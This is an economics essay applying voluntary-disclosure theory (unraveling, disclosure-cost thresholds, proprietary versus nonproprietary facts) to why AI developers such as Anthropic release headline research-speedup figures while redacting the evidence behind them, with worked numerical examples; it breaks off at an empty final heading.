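# Proprietary costs and the partial disclosure of AI research speedup figures

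## Speedup figures, and why silence needs an explanation

Frontier AI developers use their own models in research to write code, run experiments and, increasingly, suggest what to try next. How much this speeds up the research matters to many outsiders, but the people best placed to know work at the developers. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) concluded that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Some early transparency laws existed by then, but none focused on how far AI had taken over AI research.

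Developers may voluntarily release much less than they know. Anthropic, an AI developer, gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". On 27 November 2026, about three weeks after METR published, a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the redacted material. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around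 twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, but declined to hand over the evidence.

It seems odd for an AI company to withhold its speedup figures or the evidence for them. If its models are improving twice as fast as before, that is good news for potential investors, and evidence would make the news more believable. Economists have a standard argument, the unraveling result, that silence would hurt such a company and that even mediocre companies end up publishing what they know. Disclosure theory, the branch of economics and accounting that studies when informed parties reveal their information, has grown in large part because researchers wanted to explain why this argument so often fails in practice.

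### Three kinds of speedup information

An *aggregate speedup multiplier* is a single number for how much faster research goes, or how much more output it yields, with AI than without it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports one from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent claimed to produce around four times as much as they would have without AI models. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

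*Technique information* describes the methods, tools, training recipes and research workflows that produced the speedup. Toner and colleagues recount that, at the Georgetown workshop, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks where a model practises and earns a score. The employee could have built far fewer without the tools. Anyone who hears the anecdote learns that the approach works, but a competitor who wanted to copy it would also need to know how the tools write the environments and how the company filters out the bad ones.

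*Compute allocation* is how a developer divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal AI agents, safety work and customers. Outsiders can try to estimate it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives figures for how much computing power the largest developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models).

A developer can publish its speedup figure, its tools, or its methods without publishing the others. It can announce a fourfold gain but keep its tools private, or fully describe a method without having measured how much time it saves. Whether a developer "discloses its speedup" is therefore at least three questions, and a competitor would use each answer differently.

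### The developer, its investors and its rivals

Models in disclosure theory have an informed party, usually called the firm or the manager, which here is the developer. The developer has private information, and *x* stands for the value of the news, which is what the developer would be worth to investors if they knew that information, before any loss that publishing might bring. *x* is therefore a sum of money, not a speed, and the models assume that investors can turn a finding about research into a price. Developers do hold information of this sort. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the risk report and extensive other data that it has not made public.

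Investors price the developer based on what it publishes. If it publishes *x*, they value it at *x*. If it publishes nothing, they value it at the average worth of developers that would also publish nothing, which is the value under silence. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the field, observes that work on voluntary disclosure typically treats the whole market as one representative reader. This leaves out disagreement among investors, which is considerable for AI.

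A developer that publishes to the world cannot stop its rivals from reading. In the simplest models, rivals make no decisions and matter only because the developer loses when they read what it publishes. Legislators also read these publications. Byrne (2026), writing for the Commons committee in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, answered White's refusal by asking for the unredacted report in confidence. The simplest models do not include readers who can make such a request.

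Private AI developers, like listed ones, have reason to care what investors think from month to month. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, two of the five developers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), belong to listed companies, whose share prices move every trading day. A private company gets a new valuation less often, when it sells new shares. Suppose it needs to raise $10 billion. If investors value it at $90 billion before the investment, they receive a tenth of the company. If they value it at $40 billion, they receive a fifth, and the existing owners give up twice as large a share for the same cash. Developers need the cash largely for computing power. Epoch AI says that rapid growth in revenue and funding has let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole. Employees who hold shares also have a stake in the valuation.

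The theory applies to private companies with little adjustment. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, points out that the investors' response "need not be a price" and can be any action that depends on what they believe. In a funding round, that action could be the terms they offer. Private companies can also show their figures to a few prospective investors under a confidentiality agreement, an option listed companies mostly lack. This weakens the pressure to publish but does not remove it, because future employees, lenders and later investors do not see those figures.

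### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, introduced the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds from zero to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

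In a simple example, four developers are worth 10, 20, 30 and 40. Investors know these four values but cannot tell which developer has which. Each developer knows its own value and can publish proof of it at no cost. At first all four are silent, so investors value each at the average, 25. The developer worth 40 is undervalued by 15, so it publishes. The average of the remaining three is 20, so the developer worth 30 also has reason to publish.

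| Still silent | Value under silence | Who publishes next | Gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | the developer worth 40 | 15 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | the developer worth 30 | 10 |
| 10, 20 | 15 | the developer worth 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | nobody | 0 |

At the end the developer worth 10 can publish or not, as it pleases, because investors know what it is worth either way.

The developers don't have to publish in this order, or in sequence at all. The developer worth 30 would already have gained by publishing in the first row, and investors can work through the whole chain in advance and value silence at 10 from the start. The result is the same because no other outcome is stable. In any group of silent developers whose values differ, the best is worth more than the group's average, so it does better by publishing, and the group breaks up. If the only silent developer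 were worth more than 10, the developer worth 10 would fall silent too to get the same price.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman and a buyer with an accounting argument that also applies to the four developers. Investors who are right on average must value the four at 100 in total, and each developer can secure its own worth by publishing. If silence brought the developer worth 10 more than 10, some other developer would receive less than its worth and would publish instead. Each developer is therefore valued at exactly what it is worth. In Milgrom's version, the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism."

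The same thing happens when there are more than four possible values. Smith uses the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, a silent student would be expected to have a 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 reveals. The expected average of a silent student then falls to 2.45, and after another round to about 2.23. Each round halves the distance to 2.0, and the process never settles at any point above it.

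Two extensions in Grossman bear on AI developers. First, vague statements unravel just as silence does. A seller who names a range of possible qualities gets the price of the worst one, so a developer that announced only that AI had "at least doubled" its research output would get credit for a doubling and no more. Second, the result doesn't require competition among sellers, because buyers' suspicion is enough to stop even a monopolist from benefiting from silence. The four developers could equally be four possible conditions of a single company, so it makes no difference that only a handful of frontier developers exist.

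### What the argument assumes

The developer must be able to prove what it publishes. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's unverifiable claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Speedup figures fall somewhere between the two. A company can count the lines of code its engineers merge, but Anthropic says its own count almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, and a median of employees' guesses is weaker evidence still. An outside evaluator helps only partly, since White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

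Investors must also know that the developer has the information. Suppose instead that they think there is a 50% chance that any given developer has measured its speedup. A developer that has not measured is worth 25 on average, and it is silent because it has nothing to publish. Investors then value a silent developer at about 21.7. The developers worth 10 and 20 stay silent because investors can't distinguish them from those that haven't measured, and only those worth 30 and 40 publish. The models in Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) work this way. Where managers clearly do have the information, Smith advises looking to disclosure costs instead. The redactions look like such a case, since METR's staff read the evidence before Anthropic removed it. But METR wrote that much of the evidence had multiple plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain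 about it, so a developer may hold a great deal of data and still not know its own multiplier.

Another assumption is that the developer cares about little besides a high valuation. Managers often volunteer bad news, which Smith attributes partly to concern for their reputation and fear of lawsuits. For AI developers, a large speedup that pleases an investor may also alarm a regulator. METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A developer might withhold flattering evidence to avoid alarming regulators. That explanation seems a poor fit for Anthropic, which let METR publish the headline finding and then told Parliament that the findings were serious.

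The remaining assumption is that disclosure is free. Grossman limited the result to information that costs almost nothing to communicate. The exception he gave was a doctor who would have to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain a contribution to ulcer research. Anthropic named a different cost to METR, and again to Parliament, which is that other developers would read the evidence and speed up. Accounting researchers call this a proprietary cost. Milgrom mentioned costly communication as a way to generalise the model, and in 1983 Verrecchia added a cost to the disclosure decision, so that only news good enough to outweigh the cost is disclosed. The rest of this analysis drops the assumption that disclosure is free and keeps the other three.

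## How a disclosure cost creates a threshold

In Verrecchia's 1983 paper on discretionary disclosure, a firm that publishes its news loses a fixed amount, *c*, whatever the news is. Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) studied sellers with a similar choice, and Smith credits the two papers with adding a cost to the disclosure decision. The cost can be the expense of producing and checking the information or, as in Anthropic's case, the loss from letting rivals read it.

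### The order of events

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu 2015), a set of lecture slides on the 1983 paper, divides the model into four steps. First, a manager receives private news about the firm's eventual value. The manager then publishes or withholds the news, caring only about the effect on the firm's price. Traders see what the manager published, or see nothing, and set a price. Finally, the firm pays out its true value, minus *c* if the manager published.

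A developer worth *x* that publishes therefore gets a valuation of *x* − *c*, because investors learn the news and also know what publishing it cost. Silent developers all get the same valuation, the value under silence, because investors can't tell them apart. Better news raises the valuation from publishing but doesn't change the value under silence, so if a developer worth 60 gains by publishing, one worth 61 does too. There is thus a single cutoff, the disclosure threshold *t*, above which developers publish and below which they stay silent.

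Zhu points out that when disclosure is costly, a silent manager may have bad news, or good news that is not good enough to be worth the cost. Investors who assumed the worst about silence, as they could if disclosure were free, would therefore often be wrong. They know that both kinds of manager exist but can't tell them apart, so the best they can do is value each silent firm at the average for all silent firms.

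### Finding the threshold

A developer exactly at the threshold gains equally from publishing and from silence. If it publishes, it gets *t* − *c*. If it stays silent, it gets the average worth of all developers at or below *t*, which mathematicians write as E[*x* | *x* ≤ *t*]. The threshold is the value of *t* that makes the two equal:

*t* − *c* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *t*]

Rearranging gives *t* − E[*x* | *x* ≤ *t*] = *c*. The left side is the gap between the best and the average silent developer. In the unraveling argument, any gap made the best silent developer publish, so the silent group kept shrinking until no information was hidden. With a cost, the best silent developer publishes only if the gap is bigger than *c*, so the group stops shrinking when the gap has fallen to *c*.

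Smith proves that such a point exists by tracking the gap as *t* rises. When *t* is close to its lowest possible value, the silent developers are all nearly alike, so the gap is close to zero and below *c*. When *t* is at its highest possible value, everyone is silent and the gap is the distance between the best developer and the average of all developers. If that distance is more than *c*, the gap must equal *c* at some *t* in between. If it is *c* or less, even the best developer would rather be taken for average than bear the cost of disclosure, so nobody publishes.

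The gap could cross *c* more than once, and then more than one outcome is possible. Take the four developers worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 from the unraveling example, and let publishing cost 8. If investors value a silent developer at 10, the developer worth 20 publishes and gets 12. Only the developer worth 10 stays silent, so the investors' valuation is correct. If investors instead value a silent developer at 15, the developer worth 20 stays silent too, because publishing would still bring only 12. The two silent developers are worth 15 on average, so this valuation is also correct. The developers worth 30 and 40 publish in both cases and get 22 and 32.

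The developers worth 10 and 20 do better in the second outcome and nobody does worse. Smith proves more generally that, of two possible outcomes, every developer is at least as well off in the one with the higher threshold. The model does not determine which outcome investors will expect. This ambiguity does not arise for many standard distributions, including the two below, because the average of the silent group always rises more slowly than the threshold.

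### Values spread evenly from 0 to 100

Suppose a developer is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100. Developers worth less than *t* are then worth *t*/2 on average, so the condition becomes *t* − *c* = *t*/2, and the threshold is *t* = 2*c*.

| Cost of publishing (*c*) | Threshold (*t*) | Share silent | Value under silence | Cost paid, averaged over all developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
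| 5 | 10 | 10% | 5 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 30 | 30% | 15 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 60 | 60% | 30 | 12 |
| 50 or more | none | 100% | 50 | 0 |

When the disclosure cost *c* is 15, the lowest 30% of developers stay silent and investors value each of them at 15, which is correct on average but wrong for nearly every one. A developer worth 5 is overvalued by 10, and a developer worth 28 is undervalued by 13. The developer worth 28 knows it is undervalued but stays silent, because publishing would leave it with only 28 − 15 = 13, less than the 15 it already has.

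In this example, some developers with above-average news stay silent only if *c* is more than 25, a quarter of the whole range, because only then is the threshold above the average of 50. People often summarise the theory as predicting silence about moderately favorable news, but with a cost of 15, every silent developer has below-average news, and "moderately favorable" could only mean "not the worst". With a cost of 30, developers worth between 50 and 60 stay silent even though their news is above average.

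The cost may also fall with time, as methods spread or go out of date. If *c* drops from 30 to 15, developers worth between 30 and 60 that had stayed silent now have reason to publish. Verrecchia used this idea in 1983 to explain why firms report some news late instead of never. It suggests that a developer might release last year's speedup evidence while withholding this year's, and the delay could be short because AI moves so fast.

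### When extreme values are rare

Very good and very bad news are usually rarer than middling news, so most of the literature uses the normal distribution, the bell curve. Call its average *μ* and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, *σ*. Let *z* = (*t* − *μ*)/*σ* be the number of standard deviations by which the threshold lies above the average. The average of all values below the threshold is *μ* − *σ*φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z* and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve to the left of *z*. Putting this into the threshold condition, subtracting *μ* and dividing by *σ* gives

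*z* + φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*) = *c*/*σ*

The share of developers who stay silent now depends only on the cost relative to the spread, *c*/*σ*. If this ratio is 0.5, *z* is about −1.13 and about 13% of developers are silent. If it is 1, *z* is about 0.48 and about 68% are silent. Doubling the cost here multiplies the silent share by about five because most developers are near the middle of the curve, and the threshold moves past many of them. A ratio of 0.25 silences almost nobody, and a ratio of 2 silences about 97%. The share never reaches 100% because a bell curve has no maximum, so some news is always good enough to justify the cost of disclosing it.

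Half the developers are silent when *c* is about 0.8*σ*, so developers withhold above-average news only if publishing costs more than that. In the even spread from 0 to 100, the cost at which half are silent is 25, or about 0.87 standard deviations, so the shape of the distribution matters little here. Suppose speedup news could move investors' valuation of a developer by a standard deviation of $20 billion. The developer would withhold above-average news only if publishing it would cost more than about $16 billion. The cost therefore has to be large when the information matters a great deal to investors, but a small cost is enough for a technical detail that would barely change their valuation.

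The ratio also implies that if investors become more uncertain about developers, so that *σ* rises while *c* stays the same, fewer developers are silent, because a developer with good news then loses more by staying silent. Verrecchia reaches a similar result in the 2001 survey with a model of a firm that also chooses how much to produce, where the probability of disclosure generally rises as the manager's advantage over the market grows. But he also cites researchers who found the opposite in models that look equally sensible, and concludes that the link between assumptions and predictions is fragile. Smith shows that when firms are silent because investors can't be sure they have any information, *σ* has no effect on how many are silent in the normal case. Evidence that developers publish more when investors are more uncertain about them would therefore favour the cost explanation.

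Investors in the examples so far care only about averages. In Verrecchia's 1983 paper they may also dislike risk, and they pay the expected value of the firm less a discount that can grow with their uncertainty. They are more uncertain about a silent firm than about one that publishes, so silence further lowers the firm's price and the threshold falls. For example, if investors took 3 off the price of every silent developer, the threshold in the even spread with *c* = 15 would be 24 instead of 30. The 1983 model still has exactly one threshold for any positive cost, the threshold still rises with the cost, and at zero cost everyone still publishes.

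### Better evidence and the threshold

In the worked examples, publishing tells investors exactly what the developer is worth. The manager in the 1983 model has only a noisy estimate, which is closer to the position of a company that has polled its staff about their productivity. Verrecchia (1990), in *Information quality and discretionary disclosure*, found that the threshold falls as the estimate improves.

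Suppose investors' uncertainty about a developer's worth has a standard deviation of 20, and publishing costs 10. If the developer's evidence is exact, valuations after publication also have a standard deviation of 20, so *c*/*σ* is 0.5 and about 13% of developers stay silent. Now suppose the evidence is so noisy that investors move only a quarter of the way from their earlier valuation towards the reported figure. Valuations after publication then have a standard deviation of 10, so the ratio is 1 and about 68% stay silent. Most good reports can't raise the price by enough to cover the cost, because investors give them little weight. Silence also lowers a developer's valuation less, because the withheld evidence would not have changed investors' estimates much.

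Anthropic seems to have done the opposite. It published a poll of its staff and redacted most of METR's best evidence. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson 2001) offers a possible explanation by letting the cost of disclosure rise with the quality of the information. Greater precision then has two opposing effects on disclosure, and a firm may withhold precise information that is proprietary. In the example, if exact evidence cost 20 to publish and noisy evidence cost 10, the ratio would be 1 in both cases, and the firm would disclose both equally often. If exact evidence cost more than 20, the firm would disclose it less often than noisy evidence.

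Speedup evidence plausibly works this way. A skeptical investor would want to know which tasks the models did, how staff checked the work and what the researchers did with the time they saved, and a rival lab would want to know much the same. But this explanation can fit almost any pattern of disclosure unless someone can independently estimate how much a lab would lose to competitors by publishing the evidence.

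### Why a developer might prefer to promise silence

A developer whose value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 can expect to be worth 50 before it learns that value. If it could commit to never publishing, investors would learn nothing from its silence and would always value it at 50. If it remains free to publish and *c* is 15, it has a 70% chance of being above the threshold and paying *c*, which lowers its expected valuation by 10.5, to 39.5.

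The developer gets nothing for the 10.5, because disclosure only separates good developers from bad ones. The good ones receive more than 50 and the bad ones less, but investors who are right on average pay the same total before costs, with or without disclosure. From the developer's point of view, the cost is what Smith calls a "deadweight loss", and the developer would prefer to commit never to disclose. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter, in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, attribute the same preference to the investors in Verrecchia's models. These risk-neutral investors want a commitment to silence before the news arrives, but afterward they prefer that managers publish good news and withhold bad news.

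In the table, the loss rises with the cost until it peaks at 12.5, when *c* is 25 and half of the developers publish. It then declines because fewer developers find publishing worthwhile. A developer whose secrets are extremely valuable to rivals may lose less from the disclosure game than one whose secrets are moderately valuable, since nobody expects it to publish.

The promise is hard to keep. Suppose every developer has promised silence and investors value each of them at 50. A developer that finds it is worth 80 could break the promise and get 65 after the disclosure cost. Any developer worth more than 65 would also gain by publishing. Once those developers have published, the silent ones are worth 32.5 on average, so everyone worth more than 47.5 wants to publish too. The cutoff then falls to 38.75, then to about 34.4, and eventually approaches 30, the same cutoff as without a promise.

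In *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013) found the same temptation in a model where publishing is free. The firm in their model wants to disclose little because a manager judged on published earnings will neglect investments that don't show up in them. But if earnings turn out well, the manager publishes them regardless of the policy the firm announced.

Verrecchia's survey describes this as awkward for the theory. If a promise would save money, firms should look hard for ways to make one, and a manager who still decides case by case must have a reason that the model leaves out. The usual reply is that no binding promise is available, which Verrecchia accepts as true but regards as little more than a convenience. A firm could partly substitute for a promise by never acquiring the information, and the survey cites work showing that this can be the best policy, but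 investors would have to know that the firm had not looked. A developer could hardly do this, since it needs to know how well its tools work to decide where to spend money and staff time.

What the developer prefers may not be best for society. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is socially best, but warned that this result seemed to depend on special features of the model, in particular that sellers cannot misrepresent quality. Smith notes that with a proprietary cost, disclosure may benefit others. If a rival lab saves a year of work by reading a developer's evidence, the developer's loss is at least partly the rival's gain. Jovanovic also found no support in the model for compulsory disclosure, but such rules have to be judged on what outsiders would do with the information as well as on the cost of publishing it.

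### Who knows the cost?

The fixed cost is often criticised because the model simply subtracts it from the firm's value instead of deriving it from rivals' decisions. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter even classify the information in Verrecchia's models as non-proprietary, because they reserve the word "proprietary" for disclosures that may affect a firm's operations. Edmans and colleagues doubt that the cost is large for many kinds of information, because sending information to shareholders has become cheap and firms already produce much of it for their own use or for tax. Rivals may also learn much from the stage of a patent application but little from an earnings figure. Cheynel and Ziv (2020) defend the fixed cost in *On Market Concentration and Disclosure*. They derived it from competition between firms and found that, in a sufficiently competitive market, the result looks much like the standard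 model. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so it may not be such a market.

Even if the cost were fixed, investors would have to know it. Few could estimate how many months a rival would save by reading an account of Anthropic's research workflow. Suppose publishing costs half of developers 15 and the other half 30, regardless of their value, and investors can't tell which developers face which cost. Values are again evenly spread from 0 to 100. Investors then value a silent developer at about 23.7, so the disclosure threshold is 38.7 for developers with the lower cost and 53.7 for those with the higher cost.

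If investors knew the costs, the thresholds would be 30 and 60. When they don't, low-cost developers stay silent more often, because investors think their silence may be due to high costs. High-cost developers publish more often, because investors who don't know their costs value them less when they stay silent. A low-cost developer therefore has an incentive to exaggerate how much its rivals would learn. Anthropic's explanation for its redactions may be entirely accurate, but a company with much less to lose would have reason to give the same one.

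Researchers have tried to estimate the disclosure cost from firms' behavior. The method in Cheynel and Liu (2016), *A Simple Structural Estimator of Disclosure Costs*, uses only the lowest value a firm discloses, the average value it discloses and how often it discloses. The even spread with *c* = 15 shows why these three figures are enough. Over a long enough period, an outsider would see disclosures 70% of the time, averaging 65 and never falling below 30. Since the overall average is 50, the undisclosed values must average (50 − 0.7 × 65)/0.3 = 15. The cost is the lowest disclosed value minus that average, 30 − 15 = 15. Cheynel and Liu found higher costs where indicators of existing or potential competition were higher, as the proprietary explanation predicts.

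In ordinary companies, the disclosure cost seems to explain only part of managers' silence. Liu-Watts (2016), in *A Back-of-the-Envelope Structural Estimator of Disclosure Costs*, applied the same three measures to managers' earnings forecasts for the year ahead. About 20% of firms that had made at least one forecast showed a positive cost, and the median cost among those firms was about 2% of the previous period's assets. Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, estimated that silent managers have information to disclose only 24% of the time.

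These results do not transfer easily to AI developers, which clearly hold a lot of information about their own research. Repeating the method for them is unlikely to work because it requires a long series of comparable disclosures. Developers have published only a few speedup figures, defined in different ways, about tools that change every few months. Any estimate of *c* therefore has to be based on reasoning about what a rival could do with each kind of information.

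### News that is more than one number

The model also assumes that all news can be ranked from worst to best. But a higher speedup multiplier need not mean a higher *x*, which is what the developer would be worth to investors. A fourfold speedup from a method that every rival will soon copy may be worth less than a twofold speedup that nobody else can match. An investor who knows only the multiplier can't tell which developer is in the better position, and a developer with a modest figure and a method that is hard to copy might gain more by publishing than one with an impressive figure.

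Einhorn and Ziv (2007), in *Unbalanced Information and the Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure*, start from the fact that firms cannot measure or communicate all their activities with the same precision, so their reports often emphasise some activities and leave out others. A developer can easily count merged code, but it is much harder to measure whether its models help researchers choose better experiments, which may matter more to the developer's value. A developer whose models are good at choosing experiments but ordinary at writing code might publish nothing, and investors who took its silence as a sign of a small speedup would be mistaken.

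The single number also makes publishing all or nothing. In Verrecchia's model, the disclosure that convinces investors also costs the developer *c*, and the manager cannot share part of the news with investors while keeping the rest from rivals. Anthropic did split its news, by letting METR publish the headline conclusions without most of the evidence. Suppose the headline alone were enough to convince investors, and publishing it cost 5, while publishing it with the evidence cost 15. In the even spread, the threshold would fall from 30 to 10, and two-thirds of the previously silent developers would publish the headline but still withhold the evidence.

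## Publishing one fact while withholding another

The manager in Verrecchia's model has one piece of news and decides whether to disclose it, but an AI developer usually knows several related things, such as how much AI speeds up its research, which method produced the gain and how much computing power the method uses. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, set out a theory of what managers disclose when only some of their information would hurt the firm if released.

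### Harmless and harmful facts

Dye defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's future cash flows. The method behind a speedup is proprietary if rivals could use it to win customers. The speedup multiplier alone is nonproprietary if rivals would do nothing differently after reading it, even if it greatly changes how investors value the firm.

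*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) defined proprietary information more broadly, as anything whose disclosure might raise or lower future earnings. A speedup figure that helped a developer recruit researchers would be proprietary in the 1985 sense but not in the 1986 sense. The 1986 definition is more useful here, because only a loss gives a developer a reason to stay silent. *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing* (Suijs, 2001) attributes silence in the 1986 paper to the cost of disclosure, and in the 1985 paper to investors' uncertainty about whether the manager has any news.

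Facts about the same research are seldom unrelated. If they were, developers would end up publishing the harmless fact, the multiplier, as in the unraveling argument, and the harmful one, the technique, would have a disclosure threshold. Verrecchia's survey credits Dye with the point that costly disclosure may inhibit costless disclosure when the two are interdependent. If the multiplier gives rivals a clue to the technique, publishing the multiplier also has a proprietary cost.

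The four developers worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 can illustrate this, with invented numbers and a simpler set-up than Dye's. Suppose that publishing a multiplier proves what a developer is worth, and that only one method, A, can produce a multiplier as high as the best developer's. Rivals copy A if they think a developer probably uses it, and copying costs that developer 25. The developer worth 40 would therefore get only 15 by publishing, because its multiplier would reveal that it uses A. In one stable outcome, the developer worth 30 publishes and the other three stay silent. Each silent developer is valued at the average of the three, about 23.3, which is more than any of them could get by publishing. Rivals see a one-in-three chance that a silent developer uses A, so they don't copy.

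This outcome has no single cutoff, because the best developer stays silent along with the two worst. Another outcome is stable too. If investors expect everyone to publish and value silence at 10, the developer worth 40 does better by publishing and receiving 15. As with the fixed cost, the model does not determine which of the two outcomes investors will expect.

Suijs finds a similar reversal in a different model, where firms don't know how the investor will respond to their news. In a partial disclosure equilibrium, they publish relatively bad news and withhold relatively good news. So a missing speedup figure need not be a low one, though an investor would need some reason to think that the figure was dangerous to publish.

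### How a multiplier points to a method

Rivals could usually infer only a little about the method from a multiplier. Suppose that method A sped up a developer's research. Rivals know that something worked, but they think there is only a 30% chance that it was A. Copying A would cost a rival 50 and bring it 100 if A was the cause, and nothing otherwise, so rivals copy A once they think it is at least 50% likely to be the cause.

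Suppose the developer publishes only a headline multiplier. The figure is a little higher than other methods would usually produce, so rivals raise their estimate of the probability that the developer uses method A to 40%. That is too low for them to copy the method, so the developer loses nothing by publishing the figure. If the developer instead publishes a breakdown by research stage, rivals may see large gains in the stages where A would help and small gains elsewhere. They then raise their estimate to 70% and copy the method.

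The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. A 30% probability that A was the cause means odds of 3 to 7. A new fact multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the fact is if A was the cause than if something else was. The headline multiplies the original odds by about 1.6, giving 2 to 3, or 40%. The breakdown multiplies the original odds by about 5.4, giving 7 to 3, or 70%.

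The developer might then publish a second fact that is no more revealing than the headline, such as the month in which the gains began. On its own, this fact would also move rivals from 30% to 40%. Together, the two facts move them to 51%, and they copy. Neither fact would cause a loss alone, so the whole loss comes from publishing the second, whichever it is. This assumes that the two facts are independent evidence. A second fact that followed from the first would add little.

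To decide whether a fact is safe to publish, a developer therefore has to consider it together with everything already public, including what its employees have said at workshops and what outside evaluators have reported. A researcher who mentions a date in a talk may not realize that it allows others to infer a fact the developer is withholding.

The cost also depends on what rivals already believe. The table applies the same two publications to rivals with different starting points.

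| Rival's starting belief in A | After the headline | After the breakdown | Effect on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 38% | none |
| 30% | 40% | 70% | only the breakdown triggers it |
| 45% | 56% | 82% | either one triggers it |
| 60% | 70% | 89% | none, because the rival copies anyway |

Publishing a clue is most dangerous when rivals already partly suspect the answer. A rival that thinks the answer 10% likely won't be convinced by the clue, while one that thinks it 60% likely would copy without it. Suppose the developer faces one rival of each of these three kinds and loses 10 for each one that starts copying. The headline costs it 10 because only the middle rival starts copying, and the breakdown costs it 20 because the most doubtful rival does too. The fixed cost *c* represents losses like these. In the even spread from 0 to 100, they would give thresholds of 20 and 40, provided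 that either publication was enough to convince investors.

In the fixed-cost model, the cost of disclosure fades as methods spread, but here it can rise before it falls. If a rival's belief in A climbs from 10% to 60% over a year as it runs its own experiments, the cost of publishing the breakdown is zero at first, then positive, then zero again. A developer could therefore have good reason in June to withhold a detail it was free to publish in January.

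Cheynel and Levine's *Public Disclosures and Information Asymmetries* models a related effect among investors, which they call the mosaic, in which a public disclosure can help informed traders sharpen their private information. A competing lab with many unpublished, half-successful experiments is in much the same position, and it may get more from a published multiplier than any investor does.

Rivals can also learn from the market's response. *How Firms' Simultaneous Release of Information Affects Market Feedback* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes patent research that found competitors are more likely to invest in similar technologies when they can extract more specific market feedback about a firm's investments. A listed developer that announced a speedup on an otherwise quiet day would let rivals see how investors valued the speedup. If the developer announced it together with quarterly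 results, rivals would learn less from the share price. A private developer gives away less this way.

### Totals and details

A company-wide multiplier mixes gains from many sources, while a multiplier for one team or one research stage points to fewer of them. Some evidence suggests that ordinary companies act as if this difference matters. Leuz (1999), in *Voluntary disclosure of cash flow statements and segment data in Germany*, compared two optional parts of German firms' annual reports: segment reports, which split results by line of business and are likely to help competitors, and cash flow statements, which are less sensitive. Firms' decisions about cash flow statements seemed to depend mainly on their dealings with the capital market, while their decisions about segment reports seemed to depend more on competition and proprietary costs.

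A total can still reveal detail if it has few components. An earnings forecast from a company with a single business is also a forecast for that business, whereas a conglomerate's forecast doesn't show which division makes the money. *Corporate Form and Proprietary Costs of Voluntary Disclosure* (2011), a finance dissertation, found that corporate form affects how much firms voluntarily disclose. Its results support the proprietary cost explanation, but not the alternative that diversified firms gain more from disclosure. Further tests of whether focused firms deliberately make their disclosures obscure were inconclusive. By analogy, a multiplier from an AI developer with one main research programme would reveal more than the same multiplier from a developer with twenty.

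American courts have drawn a similar line when companies claim trade secret protection for documents held by the government. According to a guide by the US Department of Justice, courts had recognised such protection for manufacturing and design information, but denied it for general information about a product's performance or formula when release would not reveal the formula itself. A multiplier looks like performance information, and a training recipe looks like a formula. The breakdown in the copying example falls between them because it contains no recipe but leads rivals to the method. Under this test it might well not count as a secret, but the economic cost depends on whether rivals can guess the secret, even if the document doesn't state it.

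Investors also draw such inferences. In Einhorn and Ziv's model, a manager who expects to have a measure that captures one division better than another shifts resources towards the better-measured division. When the manager publishes the measure, investors learn that the manager had it and conclude that the manager misallocated some resources. A developer that publishes its count of merged code may likewise lead investors to suspect that it gave too much computing power to coding agents. This cost would exist even if the developer had no rivals.

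### What a missing breakdown gives away

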